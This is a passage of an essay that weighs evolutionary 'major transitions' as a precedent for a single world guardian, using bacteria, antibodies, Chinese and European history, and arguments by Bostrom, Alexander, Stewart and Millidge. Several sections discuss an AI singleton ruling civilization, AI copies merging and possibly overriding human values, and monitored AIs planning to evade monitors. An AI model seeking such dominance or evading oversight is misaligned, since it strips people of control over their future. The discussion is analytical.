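Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, also considers it very unlikely that societies will become like beehives. For that to happen, an authority would have to assign people to groups, forbid them to move or have children outside their group, and let only successful groups divide. People would have strong reasons to break these rules. Rainey thinks a person and an AI device could become a single evolutionary individual much more easily.

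An experiment with two strains of bacteria, one glowing red and the other green, illustrates the reasoning. Researchers grew mixed communities of the two in 60 wells. Every 48 hours they discarded half of the communities and used each of the others to start two new ones. When they chose the survivors at random, the faster-growing green strain had taken over every community after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities with the most even mixture, both strains survived. The procedure made each community reproduce as a unit, even though the strains had not evolved to cooperate. Rainey expects that if the procedure continued, the strains would evolve ways to keep the mixture stable by themselves.

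A law could create similar conditions for people and AI. Suppose it required everyone to carry a device that learned from its user, and required parents to copy its contents to their children's devices. Selection could then act on the pair of person and device, because pairs would differ, some would have more children than others, and the children would inherit both their parents' genes and the contents of their parents' devices.

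Rainey calls such transitions "imminently realizable", but this is more plausible for the law than for its evolutionary effects. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days, while 35 human generations would take nearly a thousand years. People could come to depend on AI much sooner through learning and habit, but dependence alone would not make a person and an AI a new individual.

Rainey and the biologist Michael Hochberg proposed a broader version in 2025. They describe an AI that does not reproduce but spreads through society's institutions, learns from people and influences what they do (quoted in Bownds, *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, 2025). People would supply reproduction and energy, and the AI would handle information (Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, 2025). Rainey and Hochberg cite as early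 signs AI's influence on people's choice of partners and careers, and people's growing dependence on it for memory and decisions.

Rainey explains in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (2026) that this kind of AI would not be enough by itself. It could change which people have the most children, but humans and AI would become a new individual only if the combination reproduced and passed on its traits. This could happen if AI systems reproduced independently and formed lasting partnerships with people, or if children inherited AI from their parents. Companies might offer another route. If an AI system contained a company's knowledge and routines, someone could copy it to a new location, where it could recruit new staff. Market competition would then favor some of these combinations of people and AI over others. The Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*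 (2026) notes that Rainey does not predict that any of this will happen.

In Rainey's composites, people and AI would cooperate because they reproduced together, and selection among many composites would favor those that worked well. A guardian AI would instead restrain people who continued to reproduce independently. It most closely resembles AI that does not reproduce, which Rainey places largely outside full individuality. A powerful authority might still create composites by enforcing a law that parents pass their AI on to their children, but Rainey worries that a state could use such a law to put its own political goals into that AI.

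Even a genuine transition might turn out badly for humans. Rainey warns that humans, though they created AI, could end up like the mitochondrion, which is essential but controlled by the nucleus. Szathmáry and two colleagues also worry about AI systems that evolve by natural selection, which Szathmáry says could "replace or at least dominate humans". They want humans to keep central control over how AI systems reproduce, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research.

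### What this means for a world authority

By the strict criteria, states are not major transitions. If they were, they would be a biological precedent for millions of unrelated individuals becoming parts of a new whole, and a world authority might extend the pattern. The complex cell shows that unrelated partners can form a new individual, but it began with two microbes whose descendants came to reproduce together, whereas a world authority would join billions of strangers who would still reproduce separately.

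States show that a central authority can restrain violence among strangers. But this evidence comes from political history, which also includes coups and mass killings by governments, and the success of bodies and beehives does not strengthen it. A looser definition of a major transition would help the case for a guardian only a little, because the cultural transition that Waring and Wood describe depends on competition among many groups. It is therefore not a precedent for a single authority over all of them.

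## What suppressing competition costs in adaptability

In the earlier example of cooperators and cheaters, complete policing gave every member of a group the same number of offspring, which removed the advantage of cheating. It would also remove the advantage of doing something useful better. Suppose 10 of a group's 100 members inherit a better way of gathering food, which gives them 20 percent more offspring and harms nobody. If they keep that gain, half the group will have the better method after about 12 generations. If policing equalizes everyone's offspring, the share stays at 10 percent, and the better method doesn't replace the worse ones.

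Competition among parts tests new variants, and a whole that suppresses it has to test them some other way. It can compete with other wholes, as animals do, but this takes many animals, and each one tests only a single combination of genes in its lifetime. A whole can also let some of its parts compete under rules that make the winners useful, as happens in the immune system.

### How antibodies improve

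Antibodies are proteins that stick to viruses, bacteria and other foreign material, and they are made by white blood cells called B cells. The bone marrow produces B cells with an enormous variety of antibodies by shuffling segments of their genes, so a few are likely to bind at least weakly to any new pathogen. During an infection, these few multiply in germinal centers, which are temporary clusters of a few thousand cells in the lymph nodes and similar organs. *Germinal Center Selection and Plasma Cell Differentiation* (Sprumont and Bannard, 2026) describes how the cells there go through repeated rounds of mutation and competition, each lasting about a day.

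A round begins in the "dark zone" of the germinal center, where the cells divide quickly and an enzyme mutates their antibody genes. Each division adds about one mutation per 1,000 DNA letters, so roughly two-thirds of new cells acquire at least one. Only 1 or 2 percent of these mutations are likely to improve binding. About 15 percent weaken it, and about 30 percent make the antibody unstable or keep it from reaching the cell's surface. Many cells with broken antibodies die before they leave the dark zone.

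The survivors move to the "light zone", where other cells hold pieces of the pathogen on their surfaces. A B cell with a better antibody pulls off more of these pieces and displays more fragments of them to helper T cells. It then receives more help, so it divides more times when it returns to the dark zone. In the usual account, cells that receive too little help die. Sprumont and Bannard argue that help mainly fuels division rather than setting a threshold for survival, which would explain why germinal centers keep B cells of widely varying quality. Up to half the B cells in a germinal center die every six hours (Mlynarczyk, Fontán and Melnick, 2019, *Germinal center‐derived lymphomas*).

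After one or two weeks, the antibodies often bind tens or hundreds of times more strongly than at the start. A single mutation can account for much of this increase. In mice responding to a chemical called nitrophenol, one mutation makes binding about ten times stronger, and *Activation and maturation of antigen-specific B cells in nonectopic lung infiltrates* found it in more than a third of the germinal-center cells from the mice's lymph nodes. Some of the successful B cells become plasma cells, which release antibodies into the blood. Others become memory cells, which can respond if the same pathogen returns.

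In *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026) gave mice B cells that all started with the same antibody genes, to see how much of the improvement depends on competition. They then examined 119 separate germinal centers. Binding had improved in 117 of them, and by day 20 it was on average about ten times stronger than at the start. When the researchers simulated the same process with mutation but no selection, binding became about five times weaker. They also measured the effect of nearly every possible single change to the antibody and found about ten harmful changes for each helpful one, so removing the competition would have made the antibody worse rather than left it as it was.

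The germinal centers also missed many possible improvements, because competition can only select among variants that arise. Even after ten weeks, helpful changes that required two mutations at neighboring positions in the DNA almost never appeared.

### How the body contains the contest

Rapid division, frequent mutation and competition among cells are also the conditions that produce cancer, so the body limits where and when they occur. The mutating enzyme acts mainly on antibody genes, and germinal centers eventually shut down. B cells are not part of the germ line, so offspring don't inherit their mutations. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* reports that in mice, mutation also largely pauses while a successful B cell is multiplying fastest, which keeps new errors from spoiling a good antibody.

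The body also runs many of these contests separately. A human lymph node can contain more than 100 germinal centers during an infection. In *Spatial confinement promotes germinal center diversity and tempers immunodominance*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied mice whose B cells lacked a protein that normally helps keep them in place. Cells moved between germinal centers, the most successful lineages spread, and the lymph node as a whole ended up with less variety. Its B cells concentrated on the most accessible part of the target, while lineages that recognized other parts disappeared. That may help against a pathogen that stays the same, but it leaves fewer alternatives if the accessible part changes.

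Containment sometimes fails. Mlynarczyk and colleagues explain that germinal-center B cells can divide and mutate so quickly only because they turn down p53 and other responses to DNA damage. They also switch on telomerase, as most cancers do. The enzyme that mutates their antibody genes sometimes damages other genes, and most B-cell cancers begin in germinal centers. The most common of these, diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, remains incurable in about a third of patients, according to *Physiologic and pharmacologic role of the glucocorticoid receptor*.

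Follicular lymphoma, another of these cancers, typically involves a mutation that keeps a gene called *BCL2* switched on, which stops the cell from killing itself. Memory cells with this mutation tend to re-enter germinal centers during later immune responses, and the danger can build up because each visit exposes them to further mutations.

Confinement seems to matter here too. In one subtype of diffuse large B-cell lymphoma, 22.5 percent of patients have a damaged or missing copy of *GNA13*, the gene for the protein that Chen and colleagues removed. Mice that lack this gene in their B cells develop aggressive lymphoma (*Mouse models of B cell lymphomas on the basis of genetic features*). Escape from confinement is probably not the only cause of the lymphoma, since the mutant cells also resist cell death and need less help from T cells.

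A heavily policed whole can therefore allow intense competition in a confined place, but only by accepting some risk. The immune system also has two advantages that a civilization may lack. The pathogen provides a quick and fairly clear test of which antibodies work. The rules of the competition evolved through selection among many bodies, as did the body's defenses against cancer.

### Unified China and divided Europe

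The closest historical comparison is between China, often ruled by one government, and Europe, divided among many. Ko, Koyama and Sng calculate in *Unified China and Divided Europe* (2018) that a single authority governed the land between the Mongolian steppe and the South China Sea for 1,008 of the 1,800 years before 1800. Europe had 37 states in the year 600 and 114 in 1300. After Rome, no empire held a large part of the continent for more than a few decades.

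In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's political division was the most important precondition for the Industrial Revolution. Rome had ruled more than 80 percent of Europe's population, and no later power ruled more than about 20 percent. Scheidel examines seven periods when someone might have rebuilt an empire on Rome's scale, from the Eastern Roman reconquests of the sixth century to Napoleon's wars, and concludes that no attempt was ever likely to succeed.

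*Counterfactuals, Empires, and Institutions*, the economist Mark Koyama's (2021) review of the book, explains how division could have encouraged innovation. Weak rulers had to bargain with their nobles, which helped produce parliaments. Rivalry gave states a reason to invest in weapons, ships and overseas expeditions. Thinkers persecuted by one ruler could flee to another, and no ruler could suppress an idea everywhere. Scholars across the continent still shared enough of a common culture to read and criticize each other's work, so a discovery in one state could spread to the rest.

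Supporters of this argument often contrast Europe's voyages with China's. Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming dynasty sent huge fleets as far as East Africa. In Koyama's account, Scheidel attributes both the beginning and the end of these voyages to a monopoly. They were enormously expensive, brought no material benefit, and ended when opinion at court changed.

Ending the Ming dynasty's expensive voyages may have been sensible, but its restrictions on everyone else probably did more to prevent experiments. The dynasty's founder banned private overseas trade in 1371, and the ban lasted, with varying strictness, until 1567. Smugglers evaded it, but merchants could not openly finance expeditions. In Europe, Columbus could look for a sponsor in Spain after the king of Portugal turned him down in the 1480s. Ko and colleagues quote the geographer Jared Diamond, who wrote that in China "a decision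 by one despot could and repeatedly did halt innovation".

### Why unity was cheaper but more fragile

Unity could also hold back innovation without anyone suppressing ideas. Ko and colleagues model a continent as a line, with invaders arriving at one end or both. In the model, an army weakens with distance from its capital, and a government that leaves too many people unprotected faces revolt.

If invaders come from only one end of a continent, a single empire is cheaper than two states, because it can defend the frontier exactly as the nearer state would have and save what the farther state would have spent on its own army. If severe threats come from both ends and armies lose strength quickly with distance, two states with separate capitals can defend the continent more cheaply. China resembled the first case, because its main threat came from the steppe to the north. Europe resembled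 the second until about 1100, with Vikings, Magyars and Muslim armies attacking from different directions. The model does not explain why Europe stayed divided after most of these threats faded.

Two rival states also have to arm against each other, so the model predicts higher taxes under division. But an unexpected attack is less likely to bring down several states than one empire. Ko and colleagues' figures fit both predictions:

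| | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Tax per person in 1750 | 12 grams of silver | 58 grams of silver |
| The same tax as a share of bare subsistence | 6% | 27% |
| Wars before 1750 with more than 5 million estimated deaths | 5 | 2 |

Wars were less frequent in China, but the worst ones involved the collapse or near collapse of an entire empire. China lost about 30 million people, nearly a third of its population, between 1223 and 1292, when the Mongols conquered it. The fall of the Mongol dynasty in the next century may have reduced the population by up to another quarter. After the fall of Rome, only the Black Death caused a comparable population collapse across Europe. These figures are rough, and disease and hunger caused most of the deaths in these wars.

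Such collapses could have slowed innovation because much technical knowledge existed only in people's heads, so a society could lose in a few years what it had taken generations to learn. Ko and colleagues suggest that repeated interruptions of this kind help explain why China did not reach sustained economic growth before Europe. This is a conjecture, since they measured population, not knowledge.

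### How strong is the comparison?

The Song dynasty (960–1279) is the most awkward case for the view that unity holds back innovation. The economist Yasheng Huang holds that view, but in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* he credits the Song with gunpowder, printing and the compass and accepts that this challenges his thesis.

Huang defends the thesis with a database of Chinese inventions that he and his collaborators compiled from the historian Joseph Needham's 27-volume survey. They found that inventions per person peaked while several states competed, between the fall of the Han dynasty in 220 and the reunification of China in the late sixth century. The result held when they gave more weight to important inventions.

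But inventions per person depend on population estimates, which are poor for this period. Official records imply that China had about 7 million people in the late third century, but Ko and colleagues prefer a modern estimate of 23 million. Using the lower figure would make people at that time look more than three times as inventive as the higher one would. Huang also dates China's most inventive era from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE, according to SCCEI's *Lessons of History*, a summary of a lecture he gave at Stanford. The Qin and Han dynasties ruled a mostly unified China for more than four of those ten centuries.

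A better defense is that the Song had serious rivals. It never controlled the far north, which belonged to the Liao dynasty, and in 1127 it lost the rest of northern China to another state. Competition may partly explain its inventiveness. The historian Tonio Andrade argues that China was often divided and at war before 1683, so it differed less from Europe than many accounts suggest. He still accepts that rivalry between states encouraged military innovation.

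Europe's rivalry also did great harm. Stanford News (2019) describes some 1,500 years of conflict in a "violently competitive state system", lasting until the Second World War. The rivalry also encouraged European states to conquer territory overseas, and much of the harm fell on the people they killed or enslaved there. The economic benefits took a long time to appear. Koyama notes that many parts of Western Europe lagged behind the most advanced Asian societies for centuries after the continent became permanently divided.

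The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes mostly from one comparison between two regions that also differed in geography, religion and much else. India was divided for long periods without starting an industrial revolution, so division alone cannot have been enough. Koyama finds the argument fairly persuasive but says nobody yet knows how much division mattered relative to other causes. The evidence supports the modest conclusion that several independent governments make it less likely that one ban or collapse will stop progress everywhere, but it does not show that progress required wars between them.

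### Which competition is worth keeping?

In destructive competition, people gain by harming others through violence, sabotage or fraud. In exploratory competition, they try different ideas, products or policies, and others can adopt whatever works. One way to tell the two apart is to ask what would happen if everyone copied the winner. Bread would become cheaper if every bakery in a city copied the one with the most efficient oven, but there would soon be no bread if every baker copied the one who burned down a rival's shop. Likewise, a colony could not survive if all its ants behaved like the Japanese ants that do no work.

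States already enforce a rough version of this distinction. A company may drive a competitor out of business by selling a better product, but not by burning down its factory. Exploratory competition also hurts people who lose their jobs or savings, and a state can support them without protecting the product that failed. Police can recognize arson without knowing which company's product is better, so a single authority could suppress most violence without interfering in how ideas are tested.

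Dangerous technologies make this much harder. People who want a guardian usually want it to prevent catastrophes, so it would have to judge some research before anyone knew where it would lead. A study of how a virus spreads between people might help someone make a vaccine or a weapon. Allowing too much research could lead to disaster, but if the guardian prohibited too much, it might never learn what the prohibited experiments would have found. The immune system, by contrast, can test mutations instead of predicting which will work. Some people develop lymphoma as a result, but the species can survive this because it consists of many bodies.

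A ruler also has reasons to treat useful competition as harmful, because new ideas can threaten the people in power even when they benefit everyone else. In passages that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics reproduces, Scheidel argues that Europe's divisions reduced "coercion bias", the ability of powerful incumbents to suppress new ideas. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1742 that division into small states was "favorable to learning" because it limited authority as well as power.

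Huang's account of China's civil service examinations shows how successful policing can reduce adaptability. From the sixth century, the examinations drew talented men into government service and taught them a common doctrine. Huang and a colleague found that family background made no difference in the first two rounds, which were anonymous. In the final round, where the emperor presided and knew who the candidates were, those from wealthy families did worse. Huang thinks emperors avoided appointing men who had independent power. Coups became rarer, and when the Wanli emperor stopped carrying out his duties, nobody considered overthrowing him. But Huang believes the conformity that the examinations encouraged contributed to the decline in invention. The later Qing dynasty went further and persecuted writers to suppress potential dissent.

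A single authority could try to avoid this by letting regions or institutions experiment, much as American states try different laws while the federal government keeps the peace between them. Bostrom suggests that a singleton could preserve diversity within itself, and Huang concludes that technological success needs both uniformity and competition. Judging by Chen and colleagues' results in mice, such experiments would probably have to be kept partly separate, or early winners might spread before the alternatives had time to develop.

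Regions under one authority would have only as much freedom as it chose to allow. The authority could end an experiment that threatened its position and call this a safety measure, and nobody outside its control could continue the work. In divided Europe, by contrast, a king who banned a book could not stop a printer in another country from publishing it.

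## The argument for a guardian as the next transition

People who want a guardian know that a single authority might suppress useful experiments. They accept the risk because they expect competition among powerful agents to do more damage in the end. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Competition among powerful agents can destroy things that all of them value.
2. Local restraint fails, because groups that restrain themselves lose to groups that do not.
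3. Only an authority with no rivals can restrain everyone.
4. In past major transitions, parts that had competed came under lasting restraint, so restraint of this kind is possible.

The first three premises do not depend on biology, so if they are true, there is a case for a guardian even without the precedents of cells and insects. The precedents matter mainly as a reply to people who doubt that such an authority could work.

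### Bostrom's two futures

Bostrom (2004) gives the most detailed version of the argument in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He claims that if competition would by default eliminate what people value, only a singleton could prevent it, though he does not predict that such a disaster will happen.

Both of Bostrom's scenarios involve uploads, which are human minds simulated on computers from detailed brain scans. In the first scenario, uploads find it cheaper to buy skills than to maintain their own. An upload might buy arithmetic from one firm and language from another, and eventually hire a module to make its personal decisions. Uploads that insist on doing these things themselves gradually lose out. The result could be a rich and intelligent economy in which nothing is conscious. Bostrom objects to this outcome because nobody would be left to enjoy the wealth. He does not object to machines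 replacing biological humans, since he thinks a conscious mind matters equally on a computer or in a brain.

In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but do only repetitive work. Humor, friendship, art and play disappear because they no longer help anyone compete.

Bostrom gives two reasons why competition has not already done this to humans. Most people do not try to have as many descendants as possible, and children take many years to grow up. Uploads could escape the second limit by copying themselves. If one upload and its copies doubled in number every week, there would be more than eight billion after 33 weeks. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until most copies could barely afford to run. Even expanding into space at the speed of light would not prevent this, because reachable resources would still grow more slowly than the population.

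Art and play might survive as displays, as the peacock's tail did, because they are hard to fake and show spare ability. Bostrom doubts this because uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor who could inspect a mind directly would learn more with fewer resources. Some hard-to-fake displays, such as gang violence, are also not worth preserving.

### Changing what pays

A society could try to stop harmful variants from arising, or it could change the conditions that let them spread. Bostrom thinks the first approach would not work on its own. Uploads could check that each copy matched the original before running it, but minds also change as they learn, add new abilities and combine with other minds. Preventing all such changes would require a society that never changed. Harmful variants also already exist, since some people alive today would happily give up leisure or outsource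 their thinking to get ahead.

Bostrom therefore prefers to change incentives, mainly through taxes and subsidies. Suppose that a full mind earns 100 a year, a mind that has outsourced most of its functions earns 120, and a society has equal numbers of each. Banning outsourcing would reduce average income from 110 to 100. A tax of about 8.3 percent on the outsourcers, paid to the full minds, would leave both with 110, so neither type would have an advantage and the society would keep the extra output. This is a form of policing, like the controls in genomes and beehives. Bostrom would also leave alone any unconscious machines that are harmless or useful.

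Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that people who value conscious life would pay for it without a tax. More productive agents might persuade governments to favor them, or might rob the others. The payers' values might drift over the generations. And each person's contribution would make almost no difference to the distant future, so everyone would be tempted to leave the expense to others.

### Why Bostrom thinks it takes a singleton

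If everyone in a neighboring society outsources and nobody pays the tax, its members earn 120 each, compared with 110 in the first society. If an income of 100 is just enough to keep a population steady, the first society grows by 10 percent each generation and its neighbor by 20 percent. If the two start at equal size, the first society's share of their combined population falls to about 30 percent after ten generations and about 1 percent after 50.

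In terms of the Price equation, the tax removes the difference within the society but not the difference between societies, so selection "would simply reemerge at a higher level", as Bostrom writes. A singleton has no external competitors, so no higher-level selection can act against it for protecting art or leisure, or improve it as selection improved bodies and colonies.

But a society can lose share and still grow. After 50 generations, the first society in the example is more than 100 times its original size. Its restraint is fatal only if its neighbor can take what it has. Bostrom doubts that property rights would hold against much more powerful agents. Even if they did, he would consider it a terrible loss for nearly all the unclaimed resources of space to go to agents that did nothing worthwhile with them. People who care less about distant galaxies will find this part of the argument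 weaker.

He also considers whether a war among many agents might end well without a singleton. Advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance, and those that valued art and leisure could bargain for protection before they joined. But a winning alliance that enforced its own rules forever would be a singleton, and creating one directly would avoid the war.

Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, requires only that a singleton can prevent threats to its own supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation. A world democracy, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine would qualify, and so would a moral code that its followers enforced everywhere. An AI singleton might operate almost unnoticed and enforce only a few basic rules. Any of these could prevent arms races and stop one group from using a decisive technology against everyone else.

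Some coordination might not need a permanent authority. Bunzl (2023), in *Governing a Shared World*, proposes that nations negotiate packages of policies and adopt them at the same time, so that no nation loses by going first. He points to the 2008 financial crisis, when the major central banks together cut interest rates by half a percentage point. That was an easy case, since a country in a crisis has its own reasons to cut rates. Persuading rivals to give up a weapon is harder, because each gains if it secretly keeps its own.

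Bostrom thinks a singleton is more likely than not to form eventually. He points to the growth of human organization from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, citing Robert Wright's book *Nonzero*. His evidence comes from social history, and he does not appeal to cells joining into multicellular organisms. The trend is less steady than the list suggests, since the Persian Empire may have held a larger share of the world's people than any state does today.

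Bostrom acknowledges that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. A badly run state may fall behind its competitors, its people may emigrate, and neighbors may invade it or offer a model for reform. None of this could correct a singleton that became cruel or stagnant. A good singleton, though, might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it. The surveillance that helped a singleton form could also keep it in power indefinitely. His 2004 paper ends with a similar warning that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent.

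### Alexander's gardener

The blogger Scott Alexander made a more emotional case in his 2014 essay "Meditations on Moloch". He uses Moloch, a god to whom people sacrificed children, as a name for competition that nobody controls. In one of his examples, rats settle on an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. Once the island is full, rats that give up art to look for food leave more offspring, and eventually no rat makes art. The survivors are no better off, because they all made the same sacrifice.

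Alexander lists four things that have kept competition from going this far in human societies. Resources have sometimes been plentiful. Human bodies have limits, so even a cruel employer has to let workers sleep. Companies and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters. People can also coordinate, for example through governments. He expects technology to weaken the first three. Machines do not need sleep, and a company that can replace its workers no longer has to please them. A country that tried to protect its values by isolating itself would still face foreign armies, diseases and economic competition.

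Alexander's solution is to put a superintelligent AI that shares human values in charge of the universe. He calls this AI a gardener, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith identifies it with Bostrom's singleton. Alexander compares it to an absolute monarch, who has already won every competition and so doesn't need to sacrifice anything to win. Real monarchs have never been in that position, since they depend on generals and officials who might replace them. An AI that could enforce its own decisions would come closer, but it would also lose the restraint that dependence on other people imposes on a ruler.

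Alexander acknowledges that central control risks another Stalin. Carlsmith thinks Alexander takes that risk anyway, and points out that his argument leaves many factual questions open. Nobody knows how much of a disadvantage kindness or honesty would be among advanced agents, or how well such agents would coordinate without a ruler. If honest agents make better partners, for example, competition might favor honesty.

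Alexander's own parable *The Goddess of Everything Else* (2015) suggests something similar. Competing cells join together, some as eyes and some as neurons. The animals they form reach new islands and multiply far more than the cells that stayed behind. A goddess of cancer then urges the cells inside them to compete again. In the story, cooperation spreads because it is more successful. This fits the history of multicellular life better than the idea of a gardener imposing order from above.

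### Stewart's managers

The theorist John Stewart relies much more on the biological precedents. In *Evolution's Arrow* (2000), he argued that evolution tends toward cooperation on ever larger scales, with a planetary society as the next stage. *The Trajectory of Evolution and Its Implications for Humanity* (Stewart 2019) attributes this tendency to management. Stewart defines a manager as any process that can reward cooperators and suppress cheaters. The manager takes part of what cooperation produces, so, like a stationary bandit, it gains when the group does well.

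In Stewart's theory, some managers are separate from what they manage. He suggests that RNA managed the first cells by supporting useful enzymes and suppressing wasteful reactions, much as a government funds an army and punishes thieves. In bodies and insect colonies, he says, the management is internal, because every member inherits the same tendencies to cooperate and to punish. *Towards a general theory of the major cooperative evolutionary transitions* (Stewart, 2020) applies the theory to all the transitions in which smaller units combined.

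Stewart believes that nations now need a manager of their own. If one country raises its minimum wage or tightens its pollution rules, companies can move to one that hasn't. Each government then has a reason to weaken its protections, even if none wants to. He thinks only global governance could set minimum standards for all of them.

The main difficulty with this theory is its broad definition of management. Honeybee workers that eat each other's eggs are managers in Stewart's sense, and so, presumably, are the genes that suppress selfish genes. These cases show that policing matters, but none has a central authority, so they do not show that a civilization needs one.

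The theory also gives kinship too small a part. In an email that Bunzl quotes, Stewart explains the lack of conflict among a body's cells by saying that they have the same DNA, "i.e. the same governance". But shared DNA also gives cells the same evolutionary interest, while people who live under the same law can still have conflicting interests. And as the bobtail squid shows, effective management need not lead to a major transition.

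Turney (2021) notes that most of Stewart's examples come from human societies. *Major Cooperative Transitions and Management Theory in the Game of Life* describes his test of the theory in a computer simulation. The Game of Life is a grid of squares that switch on and off according to how many of their neighbors are on. Turney let patterns evolve by competing to fill the grid, and occasionally fused two. A square needs three neighbors that are on to switch on itself. Turney called a pattern a worker if it usually supplied two or three of those neighbors, and a manager if it usually supplied only one.

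All 844 fused pairs began as two workers. By the end, about 60 percent consisted of a manager and a worker, 30 percent of two managers and 10 percent of two workers. Turney takes this as support for Stewart, especially since most of the successful pairs were mixed. But if the same numbers of managers and workers had paired at random, 48 percent of the pairs would have been mixed. More importantly, a manager in the simulation only assists with production, whereas Stewart's managers are supposed to detect and punish cheaters.

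Stewart takes the loss of adaptability seriously and proposes a market in government, in which entrepreneurs would design laws, taxes or school systems and sell them to the groups of citizens who would benefit. No government would have the sole right to decide how people were governed. This might produce better laws, but someone would have to enforce them and keep the sellers honest. That enforcer would be much harder to replace than a school system.

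Stewart also accepts that a global organization would have no rivals on Earth, so competition could not improve it and people would have to build it deliberately. *Strategies for Advancing Evolution*, a plan for a movement with this aim, recommends recruiting senior people in government and business who would use their organizations' resources to help the movement grow, even where those organizations had not adopted its goals. This resembles the exploitation of shared resources that the global system is meant to prevent.

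### Millidge's merged minds

In a talk published in January 2026, the AI researcher Beren Millidge asked what might happen if many AI systems coexisted and none took over. He thinks they could become much better at cooperating than people are. Two AI systems might exchange their internal states directly instead of describing their thoughts in words. They might also detect deception by reading each other's states.

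AI could remove an old limit on the size of empires. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer a province had to worry that the general would keep it. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge suggests that minds might therefore merge into much larger ones, as single cells once formed multicellular bodies. Some parts of a merged mind might start reproducing for their own benefit, which he calls mind cancer. The defense would be alignment, meaning methods for making AI systems pursue their intended aims.

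Distance would limit how large such a mind could grow. Signals take minutes to cross a structure built around the sun and more than four years to reach the nearest star. A copy sent that far would have to act alone and might change before anyone could correct it. Millidge also thinks minds might merge only temporarily, as slime mold cells do.

Millidge accepts that the merging might end in a singleton, but he is not arguing for a guardian. He doubts that competition would destroy everything people value, because competition produced those values. Kindness and anger at cheaters evolved among individuals who gained from working together and could punish anyone who did not cooperate. That process requires agents of roughly equal power, since a single dominant agent has nothing to fear from the others. A singleton would remove that condition, so he thinks everything would depend on whether its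 makers had aligned it correctly.

He is hopeful about cooperation, but his account does not guarantee a place for humans. Agents cooperate with those who can help or harm them, and people might eventually be able to do neither.

### From cells to copies

Between them, these writers suggest an artificial counterpart for most of the mechanisms that hold bodies and colonies together.

| Biological mechanism | Proposed counterpart | Where the counterpart is stronger | Where it is weaker |
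|---|---|---|---|
| Cells in a body are clones | Identical AI copies | Copies can also share memories and plans | Identical copies can have rival goals |
| Each body grows from one cell | Checking every copy against the original | A check can catch a change before the copy runs | A perfect copy keeps the original's flaws |
| Immune cells look for abnormal proteins | Monitoring | A monitor might read an AI's internal states | The targets can plan ways to evade it |
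| Workers eat other workers' eggs | Taxes and bans | Lawmakers can act before harm occurs and adjust the rules | Many of those affected have reason to resist |

AI copies seem the closest match. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argued that competition could favor groups of related uploads whose members were willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. A talk the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compared such groups to social insects. A copy might agree to be deleted after finishing a task if others like it would continue.

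But identical AIs can still have conflicting goals. Two rival companies could each run a copy of the same AI, with each copy set to help its own company win. A body's cells avoid this conflict because natural selection favors cooperation among cells whose genes are passed on through the same eggs or sperm. Designers would have to give the AI copies a common goal, and copies with different experiences might still come to interpret it differently.

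A bottleneck lets mutations through and leaves selection between bodies to remove the harmful ones. Checked copying instead prevents changes from being copied at all, but it cannot show whether the original was any good. As a safeguard, Bostrom suggests that a mind that wants to change itself could first make a trusted copy with the power to reverse the changes if they turned out badly.

Errors could also accumulate over many rounds of copying. If each space probe in a line builds the next, with a 1 in 1,000 chance each time that a dangerous flaw gets through, the chance of at least one flaw after 1,000 probes is 63 percent. Bostrom proposes tightening the checks as technology improves so that the risk per probe approaches zero, but it would have to fall fast enough. If it halved with every probe, the total risk would never exceed 0.2 percent. If it fell only to 1 in 2,000 for the second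 probe, 1 in 3,000 for the third and so on, a flaw would be certain to get through eventually, even though the risk per probe would still approach zero.

Monitoring would have trouble with false alarms, as the immune system does. Suppose one person in a million is planning a catastrophe, and a monitoring system detects 99 percent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in 1,000. Among eight billion people, it would catch 7,920 of the 8,000 plotters, miss the other 80, and flag about eight million innocent people. A body can live for decades with some dangerous cells, but a guardian might fail completely if it missed one person with a sufficiently destructive weapon.

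Taxes and bans are more flexible than egg-eating, but they have less natural support. If a honeybee worker's egg survives, nearly all the other workers lose genetically. In the earlier tax example, the more productive half of the population pays a tax that benefits the other half, and its productivity may give it the means to change or evade the law.

### People are not clones

All of these counterparts work better on AI systems than on people. A guardian could copy an AI, inspect its internal states and correct its goals, but it could not do this to eight billion humans, who are nearly all unrelated, have their own aims and raise their own children. Making people as alike as the cells of a body would destroy much of what Bostrom and Alexander want a guardian to protect.

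If a major transition occurred, it might therefore involve only the AI copies. They could become parts of a new individual while people remained outside it, as the population it governed. Shulman thought that groups of cooperating copies might help solve global coordination problems but might also be better able to override human values. Unlike a body's cells, an AI guardian would have no genetic stake in the next generation, so its reasons for protecting human children would have to come entirely from the goals its designers gave it.

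## A guardian without rivals

Bodies and insect colonies police their parts well because the ones that policed badly left fewer descendants. A guardian over all of civilization would have no competitors to replace it if it did its job badly, so selection would not improve its policing.

In the earlier example of cooperators and cheaters, complete policing could hold the cooperators at 50 percent even if all twenty individuals formed one population. But the policing also has to last. Suppose ten of the twenty do the policing and leave 3.5 offspring each as a result, while the other ten leave 4. The share who police falls to 47 percent in the next generation and, if nothing else changes, to about 6 percent after twenty generations. If there were many groups, those that had lost their police would fall behind the others, which could reverse the decline, but with only one group the between-group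 term of the Price equation is zero.

States avoid this by taxing everyone to pay the police, and a guardian could do the same. But then the policing lasts only as long as whoever controls the tax wants it to.

### Only one planet

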